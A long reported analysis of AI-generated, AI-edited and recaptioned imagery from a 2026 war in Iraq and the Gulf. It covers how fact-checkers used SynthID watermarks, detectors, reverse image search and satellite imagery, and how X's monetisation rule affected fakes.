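The watermark can also carry a short hidden message. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partner companies, has room for 136 bits, enough in principle to record whether the tool started from a photograph. But the public detector does not distinguish generated content from edited content. The example on Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page flags a video as "created or edited with Google AI".

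### What finding the watermark proves

False alarms seem to be rare. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of common edit. They set the threshold so that the decoder would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 1,000. At that setting, the decoder found the mark in 99.98% of marked pictures after edits of random strength and in 98.06% after the harshest combinations. The best competing system found the mark in 90.62% and 55.96%, respectively.

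Google ran these tests on its own product, and on the partner version, which may not be the version that the fact-checkers' tools read in March. Even so, at those rates a detection is about a thousand times as likely for a marked picture as for an unmarked one. The detections are therefore strong evidence that the Erbil pictures had been processed with a Google tool.

A SynthID watermark is very weak evidence about what happened in Erbil. Simons (2026) writes in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that the watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file, but also that the detector looks for media created or edited with AI. The airport picture was edited. The decoder's score also doesn't show which part of the picture AI changed. Gowal and colleagues list watermarks that cover only a fraction of a file as an unsolved problem.

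The same weakness could help someone discredit a genuine photograph. They could run it through a Google editing tool, post the result and cite the watermark as proof of a hoax. There is no sign that anyone did this with the Erbil pictures. Gowal and colleagues count forgery among the attacks a watermarking system has to withstand, but this trick would require no forgery, since the tool would add a valid mark.

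A fact-checker therefore needs evidence about the place as well as the file. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* reports a SynthID watermark in a picture from April, but also compares the buildings with genuine satellite images of US bases in Kuwait and finds no match. The mismatch is evidence that the scene itself is not real. For the airport picture, by contrast, the original photograph showed that the scene was real.

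### What a clean result proves

A clean result is weak evidence partly because some AI tools do not add SynthID. This gap was larger in March than it is now, because OpenAI adopted the watermark during 2026. Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October. Simons reports that it also reads marks from OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and that Apple will follow.

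Many AI pictures still fall outside that group. Meta has its own watermark, Content Seal, and TikTok's owner ByteDance has a separate detector for its own tools' output, according to EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union. People can also generate pictures with open-source models without adding any watermark. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, stresses that a clean scan cannot prove that a person made the file.

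A watermark can also become undetectable. EBU Spotlight found that Google's detector missed the watermark in a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. Heavy compression and strong filters can also interfere with detection, and some people offer tools they claim remove SynthID. In July, Reuters found that Meta's detector failed to recognise some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped. These failures are compatible with the high scores in Google's tests, which covered ordinary edits that leave a picture in reasonable condition. A war picture may have passed through many phones and lost quality before a fact-checker sees it.

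A clean result does little to show that a picture is genuine. Suppose a fact-checker has 200 suspicious pictures, AI made 100 of them, and 40 of those 100 still carry a watermark that the detector can read. The detector flags those 40 and finds no watermark in the other 160, but 60 of the 160 are AI-made. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a picture came from AI from 50% to only 37.5%, which is still far too high to call the picture genuine.

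How the checker asks the question also matters. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini looks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning". An answer that a picture seems authentic may therefore draw on that reasoning, and only the part about the watermark comes from the decoder.

### What AI detectors add

AI detectors look for statistical traces that generative models tend to leave, such as unusual regularities in fine texture. They do not need a watermark, but their results are harder to interpret than those of a watermark check.

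Hive gave the BOOM picture a score of 88.4%. To work out from that score how likely the picture was to be false, a reader would also need to know how often Hive scores real photographs of explosions that high, and what share of the pictures people submit are AI-made. Alphonso gives neither figure. The watermark is much stronger evidence in that check than the score.

How often a detector's flags are wrong depends heavily on how many of the pictures are real. If a detector catches 90% of AI pictures and wrongly flags 5% of real ones, then in a set of 100 AI-made and 900 real war pictures, it would flag 90 AI pictures and 45 real ones. One in three flagged pictures would be real, even though the detector is right about most of the 1,000. These figures are also invented and aren't based on any published error rate for Hive on smoke and fire.

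Gowal and colleagues say that general detectors are less reliable than watermarks, and that an early OpenAI detector for AI images seemed fragile after certain edits. They give no error rates for detectors, and they have an interest in the comparison because they developed a watermark. But their first claim is plausible, because a watermark is designed to be found, whereas a detector relies on flaws that the makers of the next image model may remove.

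Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector, which is offered to newsrooms, scores each frame and then gives a probability for the whole clip. Nvidia says the traces it detects survive compression, but EBU Spotlight had mixed results with the demo version. OpenAI's watermark checker did not accept video when EBU Spotlight reviewed it, so journalists were trying it on screenshots. If a video mixes generated and genuine shots, a single score for the whole clip may hide the difference.

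A single detector score is hard to interpret when AI has enlarged a real fire in a picture. The camera may have captured the buildings, the road and some smoke, while a model generated the flames. A score of 50% could mean that the detector is unsure or that half the picture is artificial, and neither would help a person in Erbil find out how large the fire was.

### Why the exaggerated picture is harder to correct

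Fact-checkers can correct the depot picture briefly by explaining that there is no evidence the depot burned and that an AI tool made or altered the picture. The airport picture needs a longer correction. It shows flames that never existed, so fact-checkers can't call it real, but if they just call it fake, people in Erbil who saw the smoke will have a good reason to distrust them.

The rule Christensen applied to the Kuwait pilot picture would make this one fake too. But the most important news in the Erbil picture was authentic, since attackers had just struck near an airport in a large city.

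Many standard checks would also have supported the exaggerated picture, and could have made a careful reader more confident that it was accurate. Tuquero (2026), in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, advises readers to compare visible places with maps and to look for news reports and other views of the same event. The airport picture showed a real place, news agencies had reported smoke there, and other photographs existed.

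The picture made the fire look larger than it was, which could mislead people nearby who were deciding whether to travel, keep children at home or leave the district. A small fire at a military site calls for different decisions than a blaze across the airport. The exaggeration also falsely implied that the air defences had failed badly and that the attackers could do great damage when they chose. Supporters of the militia and frightened residents could each see what they expected in the picture.

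Size is also hard to judge from a picture of smoke. Plumes have no standard height, and the lens or viewpoint can change how large one looks beside a building. Viewers know roughly how many fingers a soldier's hand should show, but they have no similar check for a fire in Erbil, so the best correction is to put the original photograph next to the altered one.

Evangelos Kanoulas, a professor of AI at the University of Amsterdam, told Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick that enhancement can alter textures, lighting and background details until an image looks more "real" than the original. It can also strengthen a particular story about an event, for example by making a crowd seem larger or a protest more violent. James O'Brien, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told them that even small changes could alter how people perceive events.

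Their warning applies to people who mean no harm. Kanoulas pointed out that generative AI can "hallucinate", or add things that were not in the original. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick give the example of Alex Pretti, whom US federal immigration agents shot in Minneapolis in January. A grainy frame from a genuine video showed him holding a phone. After someone enhanced the frame with AI, some social media users thought they saw a weapon in his hand.

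Both experts also worried that people would begin to doubt authentic images, which was already happening during the war. Tuquero describes an X account that accused The New York Times of publishing an AI-generated picture of huge crowds in Tehran, when a photojournalist had taken it. Neither expert measured the effect, and their comments were about enhanced images in general, not about viewers in Iraq. But someone who learned that AI had enlarged the fire in the airport picture would have a fair reason to question the next picture of smoke over Erbil, including a genuine one.

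## Baghdad: genuine drone videos beside old ones with new captions

In March 2026, people shared six videos as footage of Baghdad or of the skies over Iraq. Iraqi armed groups released three of them, which show the groups' own drones over American sites and are probably genuine. The other three are recaptioned footage of earlier or unrelated events. Nobody has produced good evidence that AI made any of the six, and a watermark, which answered the main technical question about the Erbil pictures, would not have helped with these videos.

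### The first strike video from Victory Base

On Saturday 14 March, a video spread on X that showed a drone flying around Victory Base and then into a building. The footage came from an FPV drone, a small attack drone that a pilot steers through its camera, which records the flight until impact. Kata'ib Hezbollah released the video and the pro-Iranian Iraqi channel Naya broadcast it, according to *Iran-Backed Militia Releases Footage of FPV Drone Strike on U.S. Base* (2026), an article on the special operations news site SOFX.

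The drone met no visible resistance. Small Wars Journal's *FPV Drones and the Exposure of U.S. Airbases* (2026) summarises a Forbes article by David Hambling, who noted that the drone loitered for nearly two minutes while its pilot looked over the buildings and picked one. SOFX identifies the target as a hardened aircraft shelter, which has thick walls to protect aircraft from bombs, so a small drone may have done little damage. The impact destroyed the drone's camera, so the video does not show the result.

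News outlets were careful at first. NDTV's *Kataib Hezbollah Releases Drone Video Of Attack On US Military Base* said the footage "purportedly" showed an attack, and the Israeli news site Ynet wrote that, "if confirmed", it would be the group's first successful FPV strike on a US target. Months later, the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Inherent Resolve* (2026), a quarterly report to the US Congress, came close to confirming it. The report refers to videos, published in March, of militia drones getting through American air defences at a base near the airport and at the embassy. An American oversight office has no motive to credit a militia with a false success. However, the report seems to rely on the published videos and press coverage, and it doesn't describe any damage.

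### Whether American troops were still there

The militia called its target an American base. Task & Purpose reports that US forces were supposed to leave their bases in Anbar and Baghdad by the end of September 2025 under an agreement with the Iraqi government. When a drone hit the Victory Base site early on 4 March, 964media's *Drone strikes logistical camp near Baghdad airport linked to US Embassy* said that American forces had reportedly left that September and that it was unclear whether any US personnel remained. 964media described the target as a logistics camp for the embassy, while media linked to the armed groups called it the US Victory Base.

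Each description fits part of the site. Victory Base was once a cluster of American camps around the airport. *FPV drone strikes in Baghdad expose US vulnerability* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site Euromaidan Press, reports that the Iraqi military and the US State Department now each control part of it. *International involvement*, a page from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), lists a Baghdad Diplomatic Support Center near the airport among the four main bases where US troops were serving in 2025. The Lead Inspector General calls the center a key logistics base and says that US forces withdrew from it only after the war began.

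The centre is almost certainly the American part of what the militias call Victory Base. If so, the withdrawal of September 2025 was incomplete, and American soldiers were still at the site on 28 February. The Inspector General does not say which day they left. More than 500 people flew out of the centre and the embassy on 9 March, and the military brought a command team and extra air defences to Baghdad to protect the evacuation. By 31 March, the only US forces left in Iraq outside the Kurdistan Region were at the embassy compound.

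It is therefore unclear whether soldiers were at the site when the drones struck. The footage released on 23 March shows a working American radar, which suggests at least a few people were still there to run it.

The base in the 14 March video could well have looked empty, because it had evacuated staff five days earlier and was under regular drone attack. A reader commenting under the SOFX article dismissed the video as AI because it showed no people, moving vehicles or American military equipment in the middle of the day. Anyone who wanted to deny the strike could have used the same argument.

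### A daylight flight over the embassy

On 17 March, the Iranian state channel Press TV shared a video of a drone flying over the US embassy compound "like a free bird". Its post said that an Iraqi resistance group had released the footage and that the drone had not set off the air defences, as Rediff's *Iran releases video of drone flying over US embassy in Iraq* (2026) reports. The group was Saraya Awliya al-Dam, the militia that had claimed drone attacks on Erbil on 1 March.

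Iran International's *Iraqi group says it flew a drone over US embassy in Baghdad* (2026) gives the clearest description of the video, which the group posted on its Telegram channel. The footage appears to show a quadcopter filming the compound in detail in daylight. Iran International, a London-based channel that opposes the Iranian government, reported that the footage was unverified.

Its article appeared at 03:32 GMT on 17 March, or 6:32 a.m. in Baghdad, soon after sunrise, so a flight in broad daylight had almost certainly taken place on 16 March or earlier. But Press TV shared the video on 17 March. Early that day, drones and rockets attacked the embassy in what Iraqi security sources called the most intense assault so far, according to Reuters' *Drones, rockets attack US embassy in Baghdad, security sources say* (2026).

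The quadcopter video shows a different flight from the drone assault on the embassy, probably on a different day. The embassy's defences fired during that assault, and Reuters reported that video of it showed projectiles hitting at least one drone. An unnamed security source told Shafaq News that Iraqi air defences had shot down all four drones aimed at the embassy, while Reuters' sources counted at least five. People who saw the two reports together could easily have taken the quadcopter flight for part of the assault and concluded that the defences had not fired.

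The footage is also weak evidence that the defences failed on that earlier day. A drone's camera can show that nobody in view was shooting at the drone, but not whether the defenders were trying to jam its signal or had decided not to fire guns over central Baghdad at a drone that was only filming. The date of the flight and the embassy's reaction to it are unknown.

### The radar and the helicopter

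On 23 March, the Islamic Resistance in Iraq published footage of a more ambitious attack on Victory Base. Misbar (2026), an Arab fact-checking site, identified the two targets as a Black Hawk helicopter and an AN/MPQ-64 Sentinel, a radar that air defences use to detect approaching aircraft and drones.

The evidence of damage is stronger for the radar than for the helicopter. Newdick wrote in *Drone Attack On Parked U.S. Army Black Hawk In Iraq A Harbinger* (2026) that the radar's antenna is visibly turning as the drone approaches, and that footage from another drone then shows the radar burning. The helicopter video cuts out just before the explosion, on or close to the main rotor. Newdick assumed that the drone hit at least one of the two Black Hawks parked there, but could not say whether it damaged or destroyed the aircraft. On 6 April, the drone news site DroneXL (2026) still described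 the damage as unconfirmed.

Some reports made stronger claims. SOFX's *FPV Drones Strike U.S. Black Hawk and Air Defense Radar* (2026) says in its first sentence that drones struck the helicopter, and only later that the video ends too soon to show the damage. SOFX also states that no air defences engaged the drones. Newdick says more cautiously that the footage shows no sign of any doing so, and points out that the defenders may have tried electronic jamming.

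The date of the attack is also unclear. Misbar says the video was published on 23 March, but Newdick writes that the strikes reportedly took place on 24 March. If Misbar is right, the attack happened on 23 March or earlier, and the later date probably comes from X accounts that first noticed the footage on the 24th. Some people suggested that all the Victory Base videos came from a single large attack, but Newdick thinks the radar and helicopter footage comes from a separate one.

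Someone had also edited the video. The helicopter appears to be an HH-60M, a Black Hawk that carries wounded people and has panels marked with red crosses. Misbar and Newdick both found that the footage obscures these markings. The X analyst Evergreen Intel compared the blurred area with an official photograph of a medical Black Hawk and suggested that the militia was trying to hide what kind of helicopter it had attacked. DroneXL describes the red cross panels as visible, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts of deliberate blurring.

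The militia had a good reason to hide the markings. The laws of war protect medical transport, so footage of a red cross filling the screen before impact would have been evidence of a possible war crime. Blurring the markings removed the most important fact for judging the attack and made the footage look like a successful strike on an ordinary military aircraft. The attack, the base and the helicopter were all real, so an AI detector could have rated the video as genuine without flagging the blurring.

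Choosing which videos to publish can also mislead people. Naya argued in its report on the 14 March strike that US Central Command always claims to have intercepted attacks, whereas the footage appeared to show its defences failing. The video is fair evidence against any claim that the defences stopped everything. But the US mission in Iraq counted more than 600 attacks on its staff and sites between 28 February and 23 March, according to the Lead Inspector General, and the militias chose which flights to show the public. They had little reason to publish videos of drones that crashed or lost their signal, so a few videos of successful flights do not show what share of drones got through.

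### Three old videos

The recaptioned videos needed no editing. Misbar's *Does the Video Show American Helicopters in Baghdad During Iran War?* (2026) examined a video from April 2025 that users presented as showing American Chinook transport helicopters in Baghdad during the war. The caption was believable because US military aircraft flew 2,820 people out of Iraq over 11 days in March 2026.

Another video showed a large formation of fighter jets, and people sharing it said that Iraqis had seen European Rafales and Typhoons returning from Iran towards Israel. Thai PBS Verify's *Distorted video of Iraqis witnessing European allies' fighter jets* (2026), a fact-check by Thailand's public broadcaster, found that the footage came from an unrelated event. The caption implied that European air forces had joined the bombing of Iran, a far bigger claim than a sighting of American helicopters in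 a city where they had flown for two decades.

The most widely checked of the three shows protesters storming the US embassy compound in Baghdad in December 2019, after American airstrikes on an Iran-backed militia. Facebook users said the attack happened after an Israeli airstrike killed Ali Larijani, a senior Iranian security official, on 17 March 2026. Soch Fact Check found the video in dozens of posts on Facebook, Instagram, X and Threads.

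This caption, too, was close to a real event. The Inspector General reports that pro-Iranian rioters trying to enter the Green Zone, where the embassy stands, clashed with Iraqi security forces in early 2026. Someone who had heard about those clashes would have had little reason to doubt a video of a crowd at the embassy's gates, especially since the building, the city and the anger at American airstrikes were all real.

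Journalists, soldiers and residents have filmed more than 20 years of war and protest in Baghdad, so someone who wants footage of a burning gate or a low-flying helicopter can find an old video online and write a new caption for it in less time than it takes to generate a video with AI.

### How checkers dated the embassy video

Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani organisation, dated the embassy video in four steps:

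1. It ran a reverse image search on keyframes, which are still pictures from different moments in a video.
2. The search led to an article by Israel's public broadcaster, last updated on 1 January 2020. The article included a YouTube video from 31 December 2019 with the same scenes.
3. Further searches led to a check by the Lebanese newspaper An-Nahar, and through it to a report that Euronews Arabic had uploaded on 31 December 2019. The "euronews" logo in its top left corner also appears in the copy that people were sharing in 2026.
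4. Soch compared the footage with news reports from 2019, which described the same attack on the embassy.

The second step was enough to disprove the caption, and the later steps established what the video showed. One picture caption in Soch's article dates the scene to March 2017, evidently by mistake, since everything else in the check points to December 2019.

An-Nahar published its check on 14 March 2026, three days before Larijani died, so the video was already circulating as current footage before the event that supposedly caused it. People still attached it to the news of his death, even though a correction had been published.

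Comparing landmarks alone would have misled a checker, because the gates and walls belong to the US embassy in Baghdad, as the caption said.

### Why the drone footage was harder

The video of the radar and helicopter had the reverse problem. Its location could be established fairly well, but not its date or outcome.

A reverse image search cannot prove that a video is new, because the original may never have been online or the search engine may have missed it. Misbar does not mention running one, and began with the landmarks. A checker using this method matches fixed features in the video to the same arrangement on a satellite picture or map. For the radar, Misbar used a concrete wall and the position of the radar itself. For the helicopter, it used a pond and a row of hangars. Both places were inside Victory Base, about 1.3 kilometres apart according to the coordinates Misbar published.

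Misbar then identified the radar by its shape and black upper antenna, and compared the helicopter with aircraft photographed in Iraq. Along with the landmarks, this makes it unlikely that a generative model invented the scene. A model could produce a convincing radar beside a wall, but it would be unlikely to match the layout of the real base in two separate places.

The picture stays clear as the drones drop close to the ground and pass behind buildings, which might have looked suspicious because an ordinary radio signal would tend to break up there. Newdick suggests that the pilots were either very close or controlling the drones through fibre-optic cable, a thin line that unwinds behind the drone and carries the video without radio. Cable would also explain why jamming had not worked. Press reports cited by the Inspector General also suggested cable, but nobody has established which explanation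 is right.

The landmarks don't show when the attack happened. The footage was published on 23 March, so the attack took place no later than that day, but the earliest possible date is uncertain. Footage from the other drone helps establish the order of events and the damage to the radar, but it came from the same militia and is not an independent recording. An overhead image taken a few days later would have been the best evidence on both questions.

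### The missing satellite pictures

Planet Labs, a Californian company, photographs most of the Earth's land about once a day, and journalists had used its pictures to check attacks in the first days of the war. Its high-resolution images normally reach customers within hours. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) describes how Planet restricted them:

- On 6 March it put a four-day hold on new images of several countries, including Iraq.
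- By 11 March it had lengthened the delay to 14 days. Al-Monitor (2026) carried a news agency report that described the longer delay as covering the Middle East.
- On 4 April it began to withhold images indefinitely, going back to 8 or 9 March.

When Planet announced the last step, it said in a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post that the US government had asked all satellite imagery companies to do this voluntarily. Vantor, the other major American supplier, was also delaying or blocking images of the region, though it told Columbia Journalism Review that it had received no explicit request from Washington.

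The timing was particularly bad for the Baghdad videos. Under the 14-day delay, pictures from 14 March would have reached customers on 28 March, a week before the indefinite block. Pictures from 23 March were due on 6 April, two days after the block began. The block also covered earlier images, so customers who had not looked at pictures of the first strike during that week could no longer do so.

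Older pictures were still available, which is probably how Misbar matched the hangars and the pond when it had little chance of seeing whether a burnt helicopter lay between them. Walls and ponds change slowly, so a picture from January is good enough to locate a video. Measuring damage requires pictures from before and after the attack.

Other suppliers included Airbus in France, which sells single high-resolution images for a few hundred dollars, and Europe's Copernicus satellites, which provide coarser ones free. Each pixel in the sharpest free Copernicus images covers ten metres of ground. A Black Hawk would fill about two pixels and the radar less than one, so these images are useful for an oil spill or a ruined district but not for this attack. Neither Misbar nor Newdick cites a satellite image from after the strike.

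Planet said it wanted to stop hostile forces from using its images to target allied troops and civilians. That was a reasonable fear for a base under daily attack, but Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iran had used pictures from an American company, and Iran had its own satellite sources. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted the case for a two-week delay because it would make the pictures useless for targeting, but he doubted that an indefinite block added anything. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, said outside checks matter most in the first one to three days after a strike, when people are still arguing about what happened. Even the original four-day hold was too long for that, and the lack of new pictures also left more room for fabricated satellite images.

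### What officials left out

Newdick asked US Central Command what had happened at Victory Base and what defences it had there. He was still waiting for details when he published his article. SOFX reported on 26 March that American officials had not commented publicly on the footage.

This silence is not good evidence that the helicopter escaped. The Washington Post later compared Iranian satellite images with older Planet pictures and lower-resolution European ones. It found damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites across the region, far more than officials had acknowledged, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The finding does not confirm the Baghdad videos, but it shows that American forces often took damage without announcing it. They had a military reason to stay silent, because confirming a hit would have let the militia know that its method worked.

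Iraqi statements were short and often came before the facts were clear. On 3 March, the Security Media Cell reported that a small drone had been shot down at the far edge of the airport perimeter, with no casualties or damage. Early the next morning, another drone struck the site. 964media obtained footage of its path and the explosion, but officials had not confirmed any damage or casualties when the outlet published.

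Even the number of attacks remained partly secret. The Inspector General's report includes a table of estimated Iranian and militia attacks up to 8 April, which it took from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. The table gives 1,221 drones and missiles for Kuwait and 2,819 for the United Arab Emirates. It has no figure for Iraq, only a note that the number of attacks was "not publicized".

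## How fabricated strike clips are made, paid for and spread

Nobody has publicly identified the maker of any AI clip set in Iraq. Fabricated clips usually reach viewers without a maker's name, unlike the drone videos from Baghdad, which armed groups put their names to. Fact-checkers have had more success with clips set in Israel, Jordan and the Gulf, and some of the people who first posted those clips openly called them artificial.

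### Two clips that their posters admitted were not real

Making a strike video takes little skill. The maker describes a scene in a written prompt, and an AI tool returns a short clip. Tuquero notes that some generators, such as Google's Veo, stop at eight seconds, so a longer fake may be several clips joined together. Othman Akram, a technology analyst, told Shafaq News that these tools can simulate a realistic military scene within minutes. Another expert, Ihab Adnan Sinjari, told the outlet that still pictures are more common because they are easier to make, but a convincing video has more influence.

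One such video shows missiles hitting Tel Aviv. Atkinson, who also checked the picture of the Erbil ammunition depot, ran a reverse image search and found the original post on Instagram. Its caption included the prompt, which asked for airstrikes on high-rise buildings, and ended with a notice that the video was made with AI "for entertainment purposes only".

On Facebook, an Australian user shared a screenshot of the video as breaking news from Israel and added that the footage "has been verified as genuine". Another post said the same clip was real video from Tel Aviv that day. The label had been lost between Instagram and Facebook because it was only in the caption, which isn't copied when someone downloads a clip or records it from a screen. Atkinson does not establish who made the first unlabelled copy, so the Facebook users may never have seen the original caption, but somebody invented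 the verification. The only signs of fabrication left were a misshapen Israeli flag and warped objects on the roofs that resembled solar panels.

The second clip first appeared without a label. On 18 July, the day after an Iranian attack on a base in Jordan used by US forces, the X account @Aldhame711 posted the video, which shows soldiers running among explosions. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Video Of Iranian Attack On Base In Jordan Used By U.S. Forces*, translates the Arabic caption, which promised "terrifying scenes" and claimed that large numbers of Americans had died. The caption had dots in the middle of words such as "dead" and "American", presumably to get past automatic filters.

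A few hours later, the account added a comment calling the video "just a simulation of the Iranian bombing". In the same comment, the account insisted that the news in the caption was completely confirmed and asked readers to follow it for more. Early viewers saw no warning, and later ones had to open the comments to find it. The comment would not have appeared with copies of the video on other platforms.

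It is also unclear whether a generative model made the Jordan video. The AI detector Hive scored it at 80.9%, but several of the signs Payne lists, such as stiff soldiers, flat vehicles and unusually smooth camera movement, would fit ordinary computer animation or a video game just as well.

### More labels that disappeared

Other clips lost their AI disclosure in much the same way. Malashenko (2026), in *FAKE Video Purported To Show Real-Life 'Moment Iran Destroyed*, traced a video of a burning American fleet to an account that had disclosed its use of AI. A 4 March post on X presented it as footage filmed by fleeing American soldiers.

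Some clips also spread from one language to another. A video supposedly showing a strike on an American base "in Jordan and the Gulf", with an American flag that had no stars, appeared on Chinese social media before it reached X on 10 March, according to Malashenko's *Video Purporting To Show Strike On U.S. Military Base* (2026).

Digiteye's *Does this video show leaked Chinese intelligence footage of Iran striking US bases* examined another clip, which had Chinese text in the top left corner that pointed to its origin. Google Translate rendered the text as "Quick Worker, Author: On the Road". "Quick Worker" is almost certainly a literal translation of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, and "On the Road" is probably the name of the user who posted the clip there. Digiteye, however, concluded that the text gave no meaningful information about the source. People who could not read the text shared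 the video as leaked intelligence footage, and the Chinese writing may have made that story more believable.

A maker can also label the file with metadata that records which tool produced it, but platforms often discard this information when they process an upload. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) argues that companies should build such records into cameras and editing software and preserve them as files move between platforms. It also recommends that the records show what someone changed, because real photographs now contain AI edits and "AI equals fake" is too crude. A hidden watermark such as SynthID survives copying better than metadata, but viewers learn of it only if somebody runs a detector.

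People can also repost old fakes as footage of new events. In September, people shared a video of an American aircraft carrier burning in the Sea of Oman, supposedly after an Iranian missile strike that month. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026) found that the AI-generated clip had been online since at least March. Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of 'US strikes on Iran' includes fake and old footage* (2026), published on 5 October, describes a video that combined fake scenes with real ones from Lebanon and Gaza. A viewer who recognised one of the real clips could easily have trusted the rest.

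### How to destroy a base in a satellite picture

Satellite pictures seem more authoritative than phone videos, and a forger can start with a real one. The false picture of Al Udeid, the large American air base in Qatar, was a pair of "before" and "after" images. AAP's findings suggest that someone made it in four steps:

1. The forger copied a satellite view of the US Fifth Fleet's base in Manama, Bahrain, from Google Maps. This became the "before" image.
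2. The forger gave the same view to a Google AI tool, which produced a version with damaged buildings.
3. The forger placed the two images together, so that the damage seemed to have appeared between two satellite passes.
4. A caption said that the pair showed the destruction of a large American radar at Al Udeid.

The Manama view gave the fake a realistic layout. Most of the buildings matched in the two images, so comparing them would have made the pair more convincing. But the AI tool had added structures at the top and bottom of the "after" image that are missing from the "before" image. Image tools often redraw parts of a picture that the user did not ask them to change, so the edges of such a pair are worth checking as closely as the supposed crater.

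Real attacks on both bases made the fake harder to correct. Al Jazeera reported that two ballistic missiles had hit Al Udeid. Genuine satellite images published by Reuters showed damage at the base in Bahrain, including to a white dome visible in the false pair. A before-and-after comparison in The New York Times also showed damage there, but the details differed from those in the false pair. The "after" image was still false, and its caption named the wrong country.

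AAP published its check on 3 March, three days before Planet Labs began to delay its images, so the shortage of new satellite pictures did not cause this fake.

### Paying for views

Money is the easiest motive to explain. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* (2026) explains that X shares revenue with eligible users based on how many people see their posts. A sensational fake can therefore earn more than an accurate report that few people open. Users need a sizable reach to qualify for payments, according to The Times of Israel's *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant*.

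On 3 March, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that users who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI would lose their revenue share for 90 days, and permanently after a second violation. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* called this the platform's first rule requiring any kind of AI disclosure.

404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026) quotes Bier's announcement, which gives two ways X can catch violators. One is a Community Note, a correction that volunteers write and that X displays if enough raters with differing views find it helpful. The other is metadata or a similar signal from an AI tool. The second method should work best against someone who uploads a file straight from the generator, but a person who records the Tel Aviv video from an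 Instagram page uploads a new file, which may have no metadata.

Violators of the rule can keep posting, and X does not promise to remove the false video. The rule covers videos, so it would not apply to either of the Erbil pictures or to the false satellite image. It also excludes old footage and video game clips. Bier did not say where a disclosure must appear, so it is unclear whether @Aldhame711's late comment would have been enough.

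Bier also said that X had traced 31 accounts posting AI war videos to a man in Pakistan. According to Bier, the man had hacked the accounts and changed their usernames to "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on 27 February, the day before the first strikes. The case fits what Tal Hagin, an Israeli open-source analyst, told Tuquero about accounts that change their identity with each new crisis. Payments are a plausible motive, but how much the man earned, if anything, is unknown.

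### After X's rule

Fakes were still common on X a week after the announcement. In *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*, Chopra, Dubey and Pestre quote Joe Bodnar, a researcher at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, as saying that his feeds were "still flooded" with AI content about the war. He pointed to an AI clip of an Iranian "nuclear-capable" strike on Israel. The account that posted it was eligible for payments, and the post got more views than Bier's announcement of the rule. Another paying subscriber ignored Bier's request to label a video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa tower in flames. The video stayed online and passed two million views.

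X did not answer when Chopra and colleagues asked how many accounts it had suspended from the payment scheme. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how widely it enforced the rule.

Community Notes are a weak trigger for suspensions because more than 90% are never shown publicly, according to a 2025 study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas that Chopra and colleagues cite. Brookings counted more than 5,000 notes that mentioned AI in the first weeks of the war. If the same rate held, X would have displayed fewer than 500 of them. However, several people can write notes on the same post, so the share of posts that got a visible correction may have been higher.

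Brookings found the 5,000 notes by searching for words such as "AI", "bot" and "deepfake", so the total is not a count of fakes. It would also include any note that defended a genuine video against an accusation of AI. Still, the share of notes that mentioned AI had risen from 1.5% around the 2024 US election to 7–8%, a change too large to dismiss as a quirk of the search terms.

False videos still drew large audiences after the spring. In June, a clip of Iranian soldiers firing a rocket at an American helicopter reached 4.9 million views. Hive rated it 99.4% likely to be AI-generated, according to The Express Tribune's *Viral video of Iranian soldiers launching rocket at US military helicopter is AI-generated* (2026).

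These cases show that the rule did not stop the fakes, but it may have reduced them. Testing that would require data from before and after 3 March on accounts that X pays and accounts it does not. Alexios Mantzarlis, who directs a trust and safety programme at Cornell Tech, called the rule reasonable in principle but doubted that X could catch most violations without also penalising genuine videos. Many people who post AI war videos are not in the payment scheme, so they lose nothing under the rule.

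### Propaganda by states and by their supporters

Some false material came directly from officials. After the bombing of a school in Minab, in southern Iran, the Iranian embassy in Austria posted an AI-generated picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's official account posted a 72-second video in which he seemed to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he does not speak. The video combined real footage of him with an AI-generated voice.

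Iran had a particular reason to exaggerate its successes. Brookings argues that Iran had much weaker conventional military forces than the United States and Israel, and could gain by convincing Americans that the war was going badly. Brookings also cites a report that used identical videos and captions, shared hashtags and synchronised posting times to trace a coordinated campaign to the Iranian government. Noon Post also describes an organised campaign, relying on an investigative report that may be the same one.

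Identical captions and timing are good evidence that the same people control a group of accounts, but weaker evidence of who those people are. The man with 31 accounts could have produced much the same pattern without government support.

The Iranian state also seems to have published only a small part of the total directly. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tracked 50 false claims in the first 25 days of the war. Most favoured Iran, but only a small portion came from Iranian state media, as The Quint reported. State agencies may have posted some of the rest through accounts they did not acknowledge, but supporters and people seeking an audience could have posted the same claims on their own.

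According to *'Narrative war'* (Chopra, 2026), supporters of both sides spread falsehoods from the start. AAP examined several posts by Maram Susli, an Australian-based commentator. In one, she presented a 2015 fire in a Sharjah residential building as an Iranian strike on a CIA headquarters in Dubai. In another, she said that the Burj Khalifa was burning, but the photograph showed fog. Summers (2026) reported in *Old videos and AI fakes cloud Middle East conflict* that Susli had shared multiple false or misleading posts since the war began.

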